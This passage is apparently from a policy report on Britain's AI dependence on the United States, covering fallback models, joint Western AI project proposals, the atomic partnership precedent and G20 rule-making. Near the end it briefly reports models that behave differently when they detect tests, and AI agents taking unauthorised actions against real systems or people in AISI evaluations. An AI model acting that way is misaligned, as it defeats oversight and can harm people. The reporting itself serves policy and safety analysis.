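| Year-long loss of all American models | 2% | 10% | $40bn | $80m | Yes |
| The same, but half as likely | 1% | 10% | $40bn | $40m | No |
| The same, but users have never practised switching | 2% | 2% | $40bn | $16m | No |
| The same, but GDP falls by only 0.1% | 2% | 10% | $4bn | $8m | No |
| Eighteen-day loss of the newest models | 50% | 10% | $200m | $10m | No |

Because the test multiplies the three inputs, a 10% error in any of them changes the answer by 10%. V matters most because it is by far the most uncertain, differing 200-fold between the short cut-off and the long one. This uncertainty is a good reason for the Cabinet Office to finish the estimate it requested in August.

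The last row implies that short interruptions like those of 2026 would not justify this fallback even if one happened every other year. The case for it depends on the risk of a long cut-off, which is unlikely but would be very expensive. With V at $40 billion and f at 10%, the fallback breaks even if the probability of a long cut-off is 1.25% a year, or once in 80 years.

Ministers can't do much about p, but they can raise f by making users practise switching to a fallback model. Instructions and software written for one model often work badly with another, and staff may discover this only on the day of a cut-off. A hospital or grid operator could switch to the fallback for a day twice a year and record which tasks failed. The Tony Blair Institute recommends a similar approach, "managed dependence", for technologies that a country needs but can't realistically replace. Under this approach,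 governments reduce their reliance on any one supplier and keep the most sensitive uses separate.

Tinline (2026) argues in *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch* that Britain can develop military AI without giving up its autonomy or the American alliance.

The value of f also depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. With a gap of about three months, as in December 2026, a hospital would lose little by switching to an open-weight model. Leicht doubts the gap will stay so small, because developers are making it harder for competitors to copy their models and may keep more of their best work private. If the gap grew to two years, an open-weight fallback could still summarise documents but might be useless against an attacker with a frontier model.

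The test probably understates the case for buying the computers. It leaves out harm to national security, and a government may reasonably pay more than the expected saving to avoid a disaster, as people do when they insure their homes. The computers could also be used for research in normal times, which would offset some of their cost. Having them would also reduce the harm a cut-off could do to Britain, so another government would have less to gain by threatening one.

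### Comparing the strategies

The costs and times in this table are rough judgements based on the figures above.

| Strategy | Cost | Speed | Protection | Effect on relations with Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept dependence | Low at first, with possible concessions on tax or regulation | Months | Weak, because Washington can change the terms | Good |
| Become hard to replace | Over $1 billion a year to subsidise a gigawatt, or long-term investment in chips | Two years at best for a data centre, perhaps ten for chips | Moderate for commercial access, weak in a security dispute | Good, unless Britain threatens to withhold something |
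| Pool capability | Small for shared testing, hundreds of billions of dollars for the full Brookings plan | Years | Potentially strong, but little so far | Tense if it looks like a rival bloc |
| Keep a tested fallback | Around $50 million a year for essential services | Months if it uses existing computers | Partial, but largely under British control | Slight, with some friction over Chinese models |

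The fallback should come first because it would still be useful if negotiations failed or a coalition broke up. Isambard-AI already has enough chips for a trial, so the government could begin with the practice days and find out which services need more chips. It would need to put somebody in charge, because a national fallback would involve at least the health service, the energy regulator and the Ministry of Defence. *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the trade body UKAI has called the government's approach to sovereignty too fragmented.

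Britain should negotiate at the same time, and the best request is probably for a security standard that would give British organisations access to restricted models from the first day. This would address the kind of restriction Washington imposed in 2026, and American officials could accept it without giving up control of their exports.

The UK should invest steadily in pooled projects that are useful even without a broad coalition, such as hosting in Norway and shared testing. IPPR may be right that a group of middle powers could eventually bargain better than the UK alone. The case for a larger commitment would be much stronger if open-weight models fell a year or more behind the frontier, because they would then offer less protection as a fallback, and the countries that control chokepoints would have more reason to act together.

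## Would a joint Western AI project include the UK?

A joint Western AI project would probably include the UK, though as a junior partner. As of December 2026, no group of Western governments is building a frontier model together, but the main proposals either name the UK as a member or describe a group it could join. In the American-led versions, the US government would make the decisions, and Britain would get access to the models in return for researchers, money and its intelligence ties. Britain accepted a similar bargain over the atomic bomb in 1943, and the United States ended technical cooperation three years later.

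### Who would join and who would decide

The fullest plan for an American-led project is in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield. He proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies, and the leading AI and chip companies. The allies would include the UK, European members of NATO, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. His model is the F-35 fighter, which an American company builds with money and parts from allied countries. The F-35 programme had three tiers of membership, which determined how much technology each ally received and how soon. The UK was the only ally in the top tier.

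The AI project would work in stages:

1. The governments promise to buy the next generation of AI chips before it goes on sale.
2. The project trains one frontier model on a cluster in the United States, with American agencies in charge of security.
3. Members use the model online, or licensed companies and public bodies in each country receive a copy of its parameters to adapt and run.
4. If the pilot succeeds, the project builds a larger cluster every year or two. It gets the newest chips first, which encourages private developers to join it.

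The licensed copy would be much more valuable to Britain than online access, because it would run on British computers and keep working even if the United States decided to stop sharing the model. It would still come with monitoring, and the United States could refuse to send the next version.

Belfield considers giving each member a vote but doesn't expect the United States to risk being outvoted. He thinks it would inform and consult its allies, then decide alone. Allies who objected strongly enough could, in his view, leave. He ranks his plan above a purely American or purely corporate project on legitimacy, safety and peacefulness, but last on feasibility.

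Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, presented his version mainly as a forecast. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would take charge of developing superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars. He suggested a tight alliance of democracies modelled on the Quebec Agreement, the secret 1943 pact on the atomic bomb. The alliance would include "the UK (Deepmind)", Japan and South Korea for their place in the chip supply chain, and other NATO countries for their industry.

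DeepMind is a weak reason to include the UK, because Google controls it and the US government can deal with Google directly. The British government could still help by vetting British researchers for secret work, but that would contribute much less than a frontier laboratory would.

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach found no merger, no trillions of dollars from Congress and no coordinated coalition by 21 May 2026, although some of the forecast deadlines had not yet passed. Since then, the US government has become much more involved in deciding when companies may release models and to whom. That partly supports the forecast that the security agencies would step in, but they have not brought allies into development.

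A third proposal leaves out both superpowers. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries with substantial AI skills and resources but too little scale to stay at the frontier alone. Its 29 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited AI scientists. The paper doesn't list members, but the UK clearly fits its description of a bridge power. Member governments would oversee the project and leave daily decisions to its appointed leaders. Members would pool computing, data and staff, and receive guaranteed access to the models.

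The blueprint projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and a leading cluster $20.6 billion. If the six G7 countries other than the United States split the cost of the cluster in proportion to GDP, the UK would pay a little under a fifth, or about $4 billion. That is roughly six times the Sovereign AI Unit's original fund, and the cluster would soon need replacing. The project would also depend on American chips, as the blueprint acknowledges, so the US government could slow it down.

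In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), Forethought, a British research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a version with stronger protection for allies. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project's founders would be the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

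The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win most decisions alone. Votes would depend on equity, and the other eight founders would share 15% of it. Britain would have just under 2% of the equity if they split their share equally and about 3% if they split it by GDP. Decisions to deploy a model or release its parameters would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four of the nine founders could block them.

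Britain would get more power from the project's hardware than from its votes. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. The project would also encrypt each model and divide it among the founders, so that running it would require the consent of two-thirds of them. An American president seems very unlikely to give Britain the power to shut down America's most important technology, except perhaps in return for something Washington badly needed. Forethought calls the note work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

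| Proposal | Members | Who controls the model | What the UK gives | What the UK gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | The US, allies and companies | US government, after consultation | Researchers, money, intelligence ties | Online access or a licensed copy |
| Aschenbrenner | The US, UK, Japan, South Korea, NATO | US government | DeepMind's talent | Unspecified, beyond a Quebec-style pact |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Bridge powers, without the US or China | Appointed leaders overseen by members | A share of money, computing, data and staff | Guaranteed access and shared licensing |
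| Forethought | Five Eyes and four chip-supply countries | The US for most decisions, founders jointly for major ones | Investment in line with its equity | Equity, 2% to 3% of votes and an off switch |

### Could Britain bargain its way in?

Belfield argues that allies can insist on inclusion. They would gain from it because they would otherwise depend on models they have no say over. They also have money, chip-making equipment, researchers and cheap electricity that the United States needs. If Washington still refused, they could withhold these and start their own project. Even if that project never caught up, losing their help would slow the American project and reduce its lead over China.

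He doubts that the threat of a separate project is credible. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China, and he doubts that they could defend themselves or that Britain or France would protect them instead. He calls a separate project "very much a second-best alternative" but thinks the possibility might give allies some leverage.

The first part of the argument applies fully to the UK, as the 2026 restrictions showed, but the rest is much weaker for the UK alone.

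Sharing costs was a stronger reason for a joint project in 2024, when Belfield was writing, than it is now. He compares the cost of a very large cluster to that of developing the F-35, which he puts at $400 billion. If the members paid in proportion to GDP, Britain's share would be roughly 6%, or $25 billion. That is a huge sum for the Treasury but about 12% of what Google plans to invest in 2026. American companies have so far found the capital without allied governments.

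Talent is Britain's best contribution, but American companies already employ much of it. Forethought says allies could threaten, among other things, to ban their citizens from working for American AI projects. A British ban would probably lead some of the best researchers to emigrate and damage the London laboratories that attract them to the country. Britain's intelligence ties are valuable too, but withholding intelligence from its main ally in a dispute over software would be reckless.

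British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* adds safety expertise, a place in the supply chain, diplomatic weight among middle powers and some AI infrastructure to the list of what Britain could contribute. These are good reasons for Washington to want Britain involved, but an American project could go ahead without them.

Britain also has a poor alternative to joining, since it could threaten to build a rival project only with other countries. Belfield's doubt about East Asia applies to Britain too, because British nuclear submarines carry American Trident missiles. A British government would think hard before leading a technology bloc against the United States.

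Britain could still increase the bargaining power of a group of countries. Forethought recommends that a few democracies agree on terms among themselves before they approach Washington, though members would be tempted to make separate deals with the United States, as in any other middle-power coalition.

### Would a single project reduce racing?

One argument for a joint project is that rival developers spend less time on safety when they race to release first. Davidson and Hadshar, who also work with Forethought, expect that there would be less racing between Western companies, though perhaps not much less, if Western governments merged all AGI projects or shut down all but the leader. Regulation could also slow a race between companies, and competition sometimes improves safety, for example when developers look for faults in each other's models.

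The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling every American company's chips could lengthen the US lead and give the project time to slow down at a dangerous moment. But China might respond by merging its own laboratories, trying harder to steal the model or blockading Taiwan to cut off the chip supply. A large official project might also be slow and bureaucratic. And if politicians had justified it as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to pause it.

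Adding allies would lengthen the lead only slightly. Abecassis and colleagues count the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips in the United States and 79,000 in the other G7 countries. By that count, the six allies would add about 7%, though this estimate is rough because the count leaves out most of the world's AI chips. The world's AI computing capacity has recently been growing by that much about every three weeks. If a single project gained a useful lead, nearly all of it would come from merging American companies.

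Davidson and Hadshar worry most about concentrated power. A single project would have no Western competitor to expose its abuses or to sell advanced models to people it refused to serve. They think a single project could also make a coup easier. They tentatively conclude that a merger would do more harm than good, but they are very uncertain.

Their analysis treats "Western" as almost the same as "American", partly because they consider DeepMind an American company in practice. That is accurate for now, so including Britain would hardly affect racing. All three leading developers are already under US jurisdiction, and the US government could regulate them without British help.

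Britain would contribute mainly by checking American power. Belfield argues that a training run would be harder to hide in a project with several governments, and that rivals would fear a surprise attack less if the United States first had to persuade its allies. Britain would be a real check under Forethought's rules but a fairly weak one under Belfield's, because a government with only a right to be consulted can't stop much.

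Davidson and Hadshar expect both the benefits and the harms of merging Western AI projects to be larger if those projects spread beyond the United States, though they think a merger would then be less likely. For example, if Ineffable Intelligence in London matched the American leaders, American regulators would find it hard to slow a race that included a foreign company, so a merger would bring more benefit. But it would also remove the only Western frontier developer outside American control, leaving customers cut off by Washington with no alternative supplier.

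A British government in that position should probably keep its developer independent and agree common safety rules with Washington. The two researchers mention one possible rule, which would require a central body to approve any training run meant to produce a much more capable model. The same reasoning applies to a bridge-power project. If it reached the frontier, it would add a competitor to the race, but it would also give Britain a supplier that Washington didn't own.

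### How the atomic partnership began

Britain has been in a similar position before. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that an atomic bomb might need only 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235, not the tons most physicists had assumed. By July 1941 a British committee had concluded that a bomb was possible, perhaps within two years, though Britain might not have the resources to build it. The government set up a secret programme called Tube Alloys, which was then ahead of the American effort.

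That October, after seeing the British findings, President Roosevelt suggested that the two countries coordinate their work or even run it jointly. Churchill didn't reply until December, and he committed to little. British officials doubted that the Americans could keep secrets and worried about what would happen after the war. The United States entered the war that December and began to spend on a scale Britain couldn't match. Within about a year, Britain needed the partnership more than the Americans did.

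Churchill and Roosevelt merged the British and American atomic bomb projects in August 1943. The *Quebec Agreement* (1943) gave Britain a veto over using the bomb against other countries and two of the six seats on a joint committee in Washington. The two countries would share scientific research fully, but would decide case by case whether to share information about large-scale plants. Churchill also let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain could have after the war. These terms reflected that the Americans were paying for most of the work.

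### How it ended, and what brought it back

In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park that full collaboration on atomic energy should continue after Japan's defeat unless both sides decided to end it. Roosevelt died seven months later. His officials had no authenticated copy of the agreement and had to ask the British for one.

President Truman signed a memorandum in November 1945 promising "full and effective cooperation". When Clement Attlee, Britain's new prime minister, asked for help with a plutonium reactor, Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science. In *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a later account of the dispute for his State Department colleagues, R. Gordon Arneson identified the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, or McMahon Act, as the main obstacle to sharing. The Act banned Americans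 from passing restricted atomic information to other countries, including Britain, their wartime partner.

Uranium gave Britain some leverage with the United States, but only enough to secure limited cooperation. Under a 1946 arrangement the two countries split new ore equally, and Britain built up more than it could use while the American programme urgently needed more. In November 1947 Washington decided to reopen talks. According to Arneson, the resulting deal of January 1948 gave the United States most of the ore, and Britain got information in nine agreed areas, which Washington interpreted narrowly. The deal also ended Britain's veto over use of the bomb.

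In January 1947, Attlee's government secretly decided to build its own atomic bomb. Two years later, the United States offered to make some American bombs available if Britain cut back its programme. Britain refused to depend on others for such an important weapon and proposed a compromise. The compromise failed too, partly because British police arrested the physicist Klaus Fuchs in February 1950 for spying for the Soviet Union.

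Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952, but the test didn't restore the partnership. The United States tested a far more powerful thermonuclear device a month later, and its officials saw little to gain from a country several years behind. Cooperation returned only after the Soviet Union shocked the American public by launching Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb that November.

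Congress changed the law on 2 July 1958, and the US and UK governments signed a broad agreement on nuclear weapons the next day. According to its preamble, both countries had made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons" (*Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes*, United Nations Treaty Series, 1959). *Mutual Defense and NATO*, a history of the American programme, describes the more restricted agreements that six other allies, none of which had yet tested a bomb, signed within a year.

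The effects of Sputnik and the British tests are hard to separate. Sputnik explains why Washington wanted closer ties with its allies in general, but Britain's own weapons better explain why Britain got more than the other allies did.

### What carries over to AI

The nuclear precedent fits AI in some ways. Britain had early scientific talent in both fields but fell behind when progress began to depend on spending. American presidents made promises that didn't survive a new president or a new law, and the informal agreements on AI look just as fragile. The Americans would also worry again about spies like Fuchs, because a stolen model is easier to copy than a bomb.

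The most important difference from 1943, when the two governments controlled the programmes they were merging, is that private companies now own the leading models, so neither government can offer them to the other. Belfield thinks the US government is unlikely to nationalise the developers, since buying them would cost trillions and seizing them would cause a long legal fight. It would more probably sign contracts that let them keep making a profit. Britain would then need terms that satisfied Google, Anthropic or OpenAI as well as the White House.

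Private ownership of American AI developers helps Britain in ordinary times, because they want British customers and will sell to them without a treaty. Nobody could buy an atomic bomb in 1946, so a joint project is less necessary now than the nuclear one was. But private ownership doesn't protect Britain from American law. The June 2026 cut-off required only a letter, whereas ending nuclear cooperation had required an act of Congress.

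Commercial use also matters far more for AI than it did for atomic energy in 1943. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that the best precedent is Intelsat, founded in 1964 to own and run a global network of communications satellites. AGI, like satellites, would have mainly commercial uses. Churchill could give up Britain's commercial claims in 1943 because the bomb mattered most. A prime minister who did the same for AI would give away most of the benefit.

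An independent British programme would also be a less effective way to regain access than it was with nuclear weapons. Britain tested its first atomic bomb five years and nine months after deciding to build one, and it was still a formidable weapon even though the Americans were ahead. The blueprint's cost projections assume that leading training runs become 2.4 times as expensive each year, which would multiply the cost about 150 times over the same period. A British model that took as long to build would be far out of date by the time it was finished unless its budget grew at the same rate.

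The 1958 agreement also didn't make Britain independent. Harold Macmillan told the Commons that American law still barred the transfer of complete weapons and that the agreement could go no further than Congress allowed (Hansard, *United Kingdom and USA Atomic Energy*, 1958). Britain went on to buy American missiles, first Polaris and then Trident, and has relied on them ever since. But the agreement has lasted, and the two governments extended it indefinitely in November 2024.

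Part of the reason is that Congress had changed the law before the governments signed. If Washington ever invites Britain into a joint AI project, British ministers should likewise ask for an exemption for members in American export law that is in force before Britain commits money and researchers.

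## Can the UK shape international rules for frontier AI?

The UK can shape how governments test frontier models, and perhaps how developers report accidents, but it can't impose limits that the US or China rejects. British summits have changed what some developers do, but only through voluntary promises. Andy Burnham wants to go further during the G20 presidency that Britain takes over from the United States in December 2026. However, Britain has no law on frontier AI, and Donald Trump has rejected any global scheme to control the technology.

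### What the summits changed

Rishi Sunak's government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Getting the United States and China to sign the same text was a diplomatic success. But the declaration created no obligations, and it is hard to name anything either country did because of it.

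A separate agreement on testing had more effect. Leading developers and a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed that governments should help to test new models before and after release. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI let the British and American institutes examine unreleased models. Some outside testing would have happened anyway, but Bletchley made it normal for governments to take part. The agreement had no legal force, so AISI could not rely on it when the White House asked developers to withhold models in September 2026.

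Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including one from China, promised to publish policies explaining how they would identify severe risks and when they would hold back a model. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, just before the deadline. This is probably the clearest case of a summit changing companies' conduct, though each company chose its own thresholds and no outsider could enforce them.

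The United States announced its own testing institute during the Bletchley summit, and other countries followed. Their institutes formed a network to compare methods and run joint tests. Its name used to include the word "safety", but it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China isn't a member, and the network can't make a developer hand over a model.

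The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio led more than 100 experts in writing the second edition, which has 1,451 references and is backed by more than 30 countries and organisations, according to techUK's *The release of the international AI safety report 2026* (2026). Cavanaugh and Singer credit Britain with shaping the science of advanced AI by convening the experts.

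The report gives negotiators a common set of facts, including that some models can tell a test from ordinary use and change their behaviour, which weakens any rule that relies on testing. It also records that all three major AI companies released models with stronger safeguards after tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. That is a real change in conduct, but the companies made it because of their own tests, not because of the report.

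### The refusal in Paris

France hosted the third summit in February 2025. About 60 countries and organisations, including China, India and the European Union, signed its declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but Britain and the United States refused. The British government said the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. It denied that it was following the United States, whose vice-president, JD Vance, had told the summit that too much regulation could kill the AI industry.

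The British objection was reasonable, because the declaration said little about the severe risks discussed at Bletchley. But the refusal put Britain on the opposite side from most of the countries whose support Burnham now needs. It also won no lasting favour from Washington, which suspended the Tech Prosperity Deal ten months later.

### The Manchester Compact

Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham's AI Question* reported that AI was not a priority for Burnham's team before he took office. By September he was offering Britain as an "honest broker" for a global agreement, according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). That month he told the United Nations that he would put AI at the centre of the UK's G20 presidency. B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) reports that he wants common principles and standards that would secure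 the "transparency and access" governments need to prepare.

On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that he wants G20 leaders to agree a Manchester Compact when they meet in the city on 27 and 28 November 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) lists the compact's four areas: effective human oversight, openness and incident reporting by developers, independent evaluation, and directing AI towards beneficial uses. AISI will publish technical proposals before G20 leaders meet in Miami in December, and Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He accepted that governments might have to start introducing safeguards before the Manchester summit.

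Burnham's core principle is that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). Almost any government could agree to that principle, but it is harder to decide what a developer must do differently, for example when its models are helping to design their successors.

Twelve days earlier, a cross-party committee of MPs had published the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in British protection against AI risks. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) that the prime minister had picked up many of its principles. Setting the committee's gaps beside the Compact shows how much Britain would be asking of others that it doesn't yet require at home:

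| Area of the Compact | British law now | Prospects in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | No controls on how developers train models or use them internally | Good for a general principle, poor for limits on training |
| Incident reporting | No general duty on frontier developers | Fair, since a US task force asked developers for security reports in October |
| Independent evaluation | No legal power for AISI to obtain a model | Fair if voluntary, poor if compulsory |
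| Beneficial uses | Needs funding more than law | Good |

The last column is a judgement based on American conduct so far. The Compact's easiest areas are the ones that would constrain developers least.

### What the G20 agreed under the United States

The United States held the G20 presidency first and used it to promote a different approach. A White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*. Ministers agreed a joint statement on 2 September after two days of talks in Chapel Hill, North Carolina.

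The G20 ministers called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", while allowing for international discussions. They also affirmed that consumers would decide which models best met their needs. Under their Carolina Principles, governments should use existing sector regulators where they can and limit new rules to problems those regulators can't address. Their consensus statement doesn't cover loss of control or include a request for developers to report incidents. Howard Lutnick called the agreement a "historic moment of unity" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026).

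Britain joined that consensus as a G20 member, so American negotiators can quote the sovereignty line back at Burnham. But the text also leaves him some openings. Self-improving AI is a good candidate for a problem that existing regulators can't handle. Ministers also encouraged members to advance "measurement science for AI", which is AISI's speciality, and to promote access to secure and trustworthy models. Britain could cite the line on access if the United States cuts it off again, though that line isn't binding.

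Trump's own objection goes further than the statement. *Burnham says the UK is building an AI defence partnership* (Stan, 2026) notes that Trump told the UN General Assembly the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI, hours before Burnham promised one set of global standards. Trump prefers self-regulation, and Butcher reports that American companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence on that basis. But according to *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026), the administration was divided even as it asked other countries to follow its lead.

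The G20 has 21 members, counting the European Union and the African Union, and decides by consensus, so the United States could block the Compact alone. Burnham could weaken the text until everyone signed it, or seek a stronger agreement among fewer countries. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying a Politico report, calls the second option a "coalition of the willing". The obstacles it lists include American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable.

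A coalition without the United States would not include the government that regulates Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The companies could sign separately, as they did in Seoul, and Burnham has already discussed the plan with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis. But in June the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). These executives appear to want international rules but may not want to defy Washington to get them.

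### China's preference and the talks without Britain

China objects to the forum more than to the idea of global rules. Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026) reports that China's vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, used the Chapel Hill meeting to call for a global governance system with broad consensus and for the United Nations to be the main channel for standards. He also defended open-source AI, so China would probably resist strict rules on releasing model parameters. The meeting did little to narrow the US-China divide that Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) had described a few weeks earlier.

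The United States and China are also talking directly. After a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, AI should stay "always under human control".

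Britain is not part of these US-China talks, although their results could matter more to it than anything the G20 agrees. The United States and China have jurisdiction over nearly all frontier developers. If they agreed on which dangerous capabilities to keep out of public models, British users would get models built to those terms whether or not British ministers approved. If the two governments also set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other, the British government could have to wait for the US government to pass on a warning about a model that British hospitals were using.

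The talks might help Burnham by giving him an agreement that he could try to put in writing as G20 chair. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but that no written statement from the talks included this. Both governments have therefore publicly endorsed some form of human control without committing to it in writing. A G20 text would be a modest result, and Britain would be recording an agreement that the US and China had reached without it.

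### Can a state without a frontier developer lead?

The European Union is the best evidence that the UK can shape international rules for frontier AI. No European company has trained a model above California's threshold, yet EU law requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them. Schwab and colleagues describe two views in the continuing dispute over whether this changes models sold elsewhere. One is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and just write extra documents for European regulators. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself. On this view, making a different version for each market would cost too much, so European rules become the global baseline.

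The second view is more plausible for safeguards built in during training than for paperwork. But the EU's influence comes from its market, and its economy is about five times the size of Britain's. A developer that would accept costly rules to sell in the EU might respond to similar British rules by delaying its UK launch.

Most other middle powers have chosen softer methods. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions and found that sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Eleven jurisdictions covered all four areas, but only five had more than one provision in each. Prohibitions covered uses of AI nearly four times as often as what systems can do, so regulators often have to wait until someone causes harm before they can act.

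These figures suggest that Britain could lead the group without passing the world's strictest law, because few members have binding rules for developers. But Schwab and colleagues think that middle powers acting individually can't write treaties that constrain frontier laboratories, though they can build supporting systems for such treaties, such as common tests and reporting channels. Anton Leicht is more pessimistic. By their account, he argues that middle powers' attempts to constrain frontier development through their own laws were always marginal and are now counterproductive, and that these countries should govern how people use AI instead.

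Leicht is right that a British ban on large training runs would stop almost none of them. He is less persuasive about evidence and reporting, where one competent government can produce something others want to copy. AISI's testing software has already spread this way without a treaty.

### Is Britain a credible broker?

Britain has brought the United States and China into one agreement before, and it has technical staff who can check what developers claim. Not owning a frontier developer may help, because British ministers have no national champion to protect when they propose a safety rule. Britain can also get the US government to consider its views. According to Butcher, the Telegraph reported that AISI regained early access to American models in October after private lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

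Beijing has reasons to doubt Britain's neutrality. AISI tested a Chinese model jointly with its American counterpart, and Britain has joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain programme. Other governments may also wonder how independent Britain is of the developers. Matt Clifford, who wrote the 2025 action plan, has taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intends to remain chair of ARIA, a state research agency. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest.

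The UK's dependence on Washington is a bigger constraint than either of these. The dispute over online safety law gives ministers reason to expect retaliation if they push hard for compulsory rules for American developers. Washington could also withhold the models that AISI needs to make its case. British officials will probably drop the most demanding proposals before negotiations start, without anyone outside government knowing what they were.

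Despite its dependence on the United States, Britain can press for reporting of security incidents and outside testing of models without challenging American control over development. The US government also wants to hear about security incidents, and it has accepted, at least in principle, that outsiders should test models. It would be much harder to propose that an international body approve large training runs, because the United States opposes new oversight bodies and would have the most to lose.

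### Whether to legislate first

Burnham wants international principles before a British AI bill, and Business Quarter reports that the government has no timetable for the bill. Narayan (2026) told Byrne in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October he planned to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that companies running critical infrastructure must report AI-related security breaches. The amendment would cover a power company whose AI system failed, but not necessarily the model's developer.

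In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a comprehensive AI law with duties proportionate to risk. The government replied on 20 November by emphasising the role of existing regulators. *Guardrails for growth* also lists as a gap the lack of a power to stop dangerous activity, which only a law could create.

The government's plan to seek shared international principles before legislating makes some sense. A British law that differed from everyone else's could delay new models and provoke a trade dispute, while shared principles would make compliance easier for companies that sell in many countries. Ministers would also avoid writing detailed rules while experts still disagree about the main risks and how to reduce them, as Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*. But a bill that waited for the Manchester summit would probably not become law before mid-2028, and until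 then Britain would be asking other governments for safeguards it had not adopted itself.

Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close gaps in their own laws before they agree internationally on which capabilities to prohibit. Incident reporting is the best place for Britain to start. California already requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", so a similar British duty would add little work for them. It could also cover gaps in the existing rules, because neither California nor the EU requires developers to report near misses, and neither combines related incidents that are too small to count separately.

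AISI has seen such incidents in its own tests. In July 2026 it disclosed nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. Parliament could require developers that sell models in Britain to report similar events, including near misses, to AISI. Burnham could then offer the reporting form to the rest of the G20. Washington could refuse to sign, but American companies selling models in Britain would still have to file the reports there.
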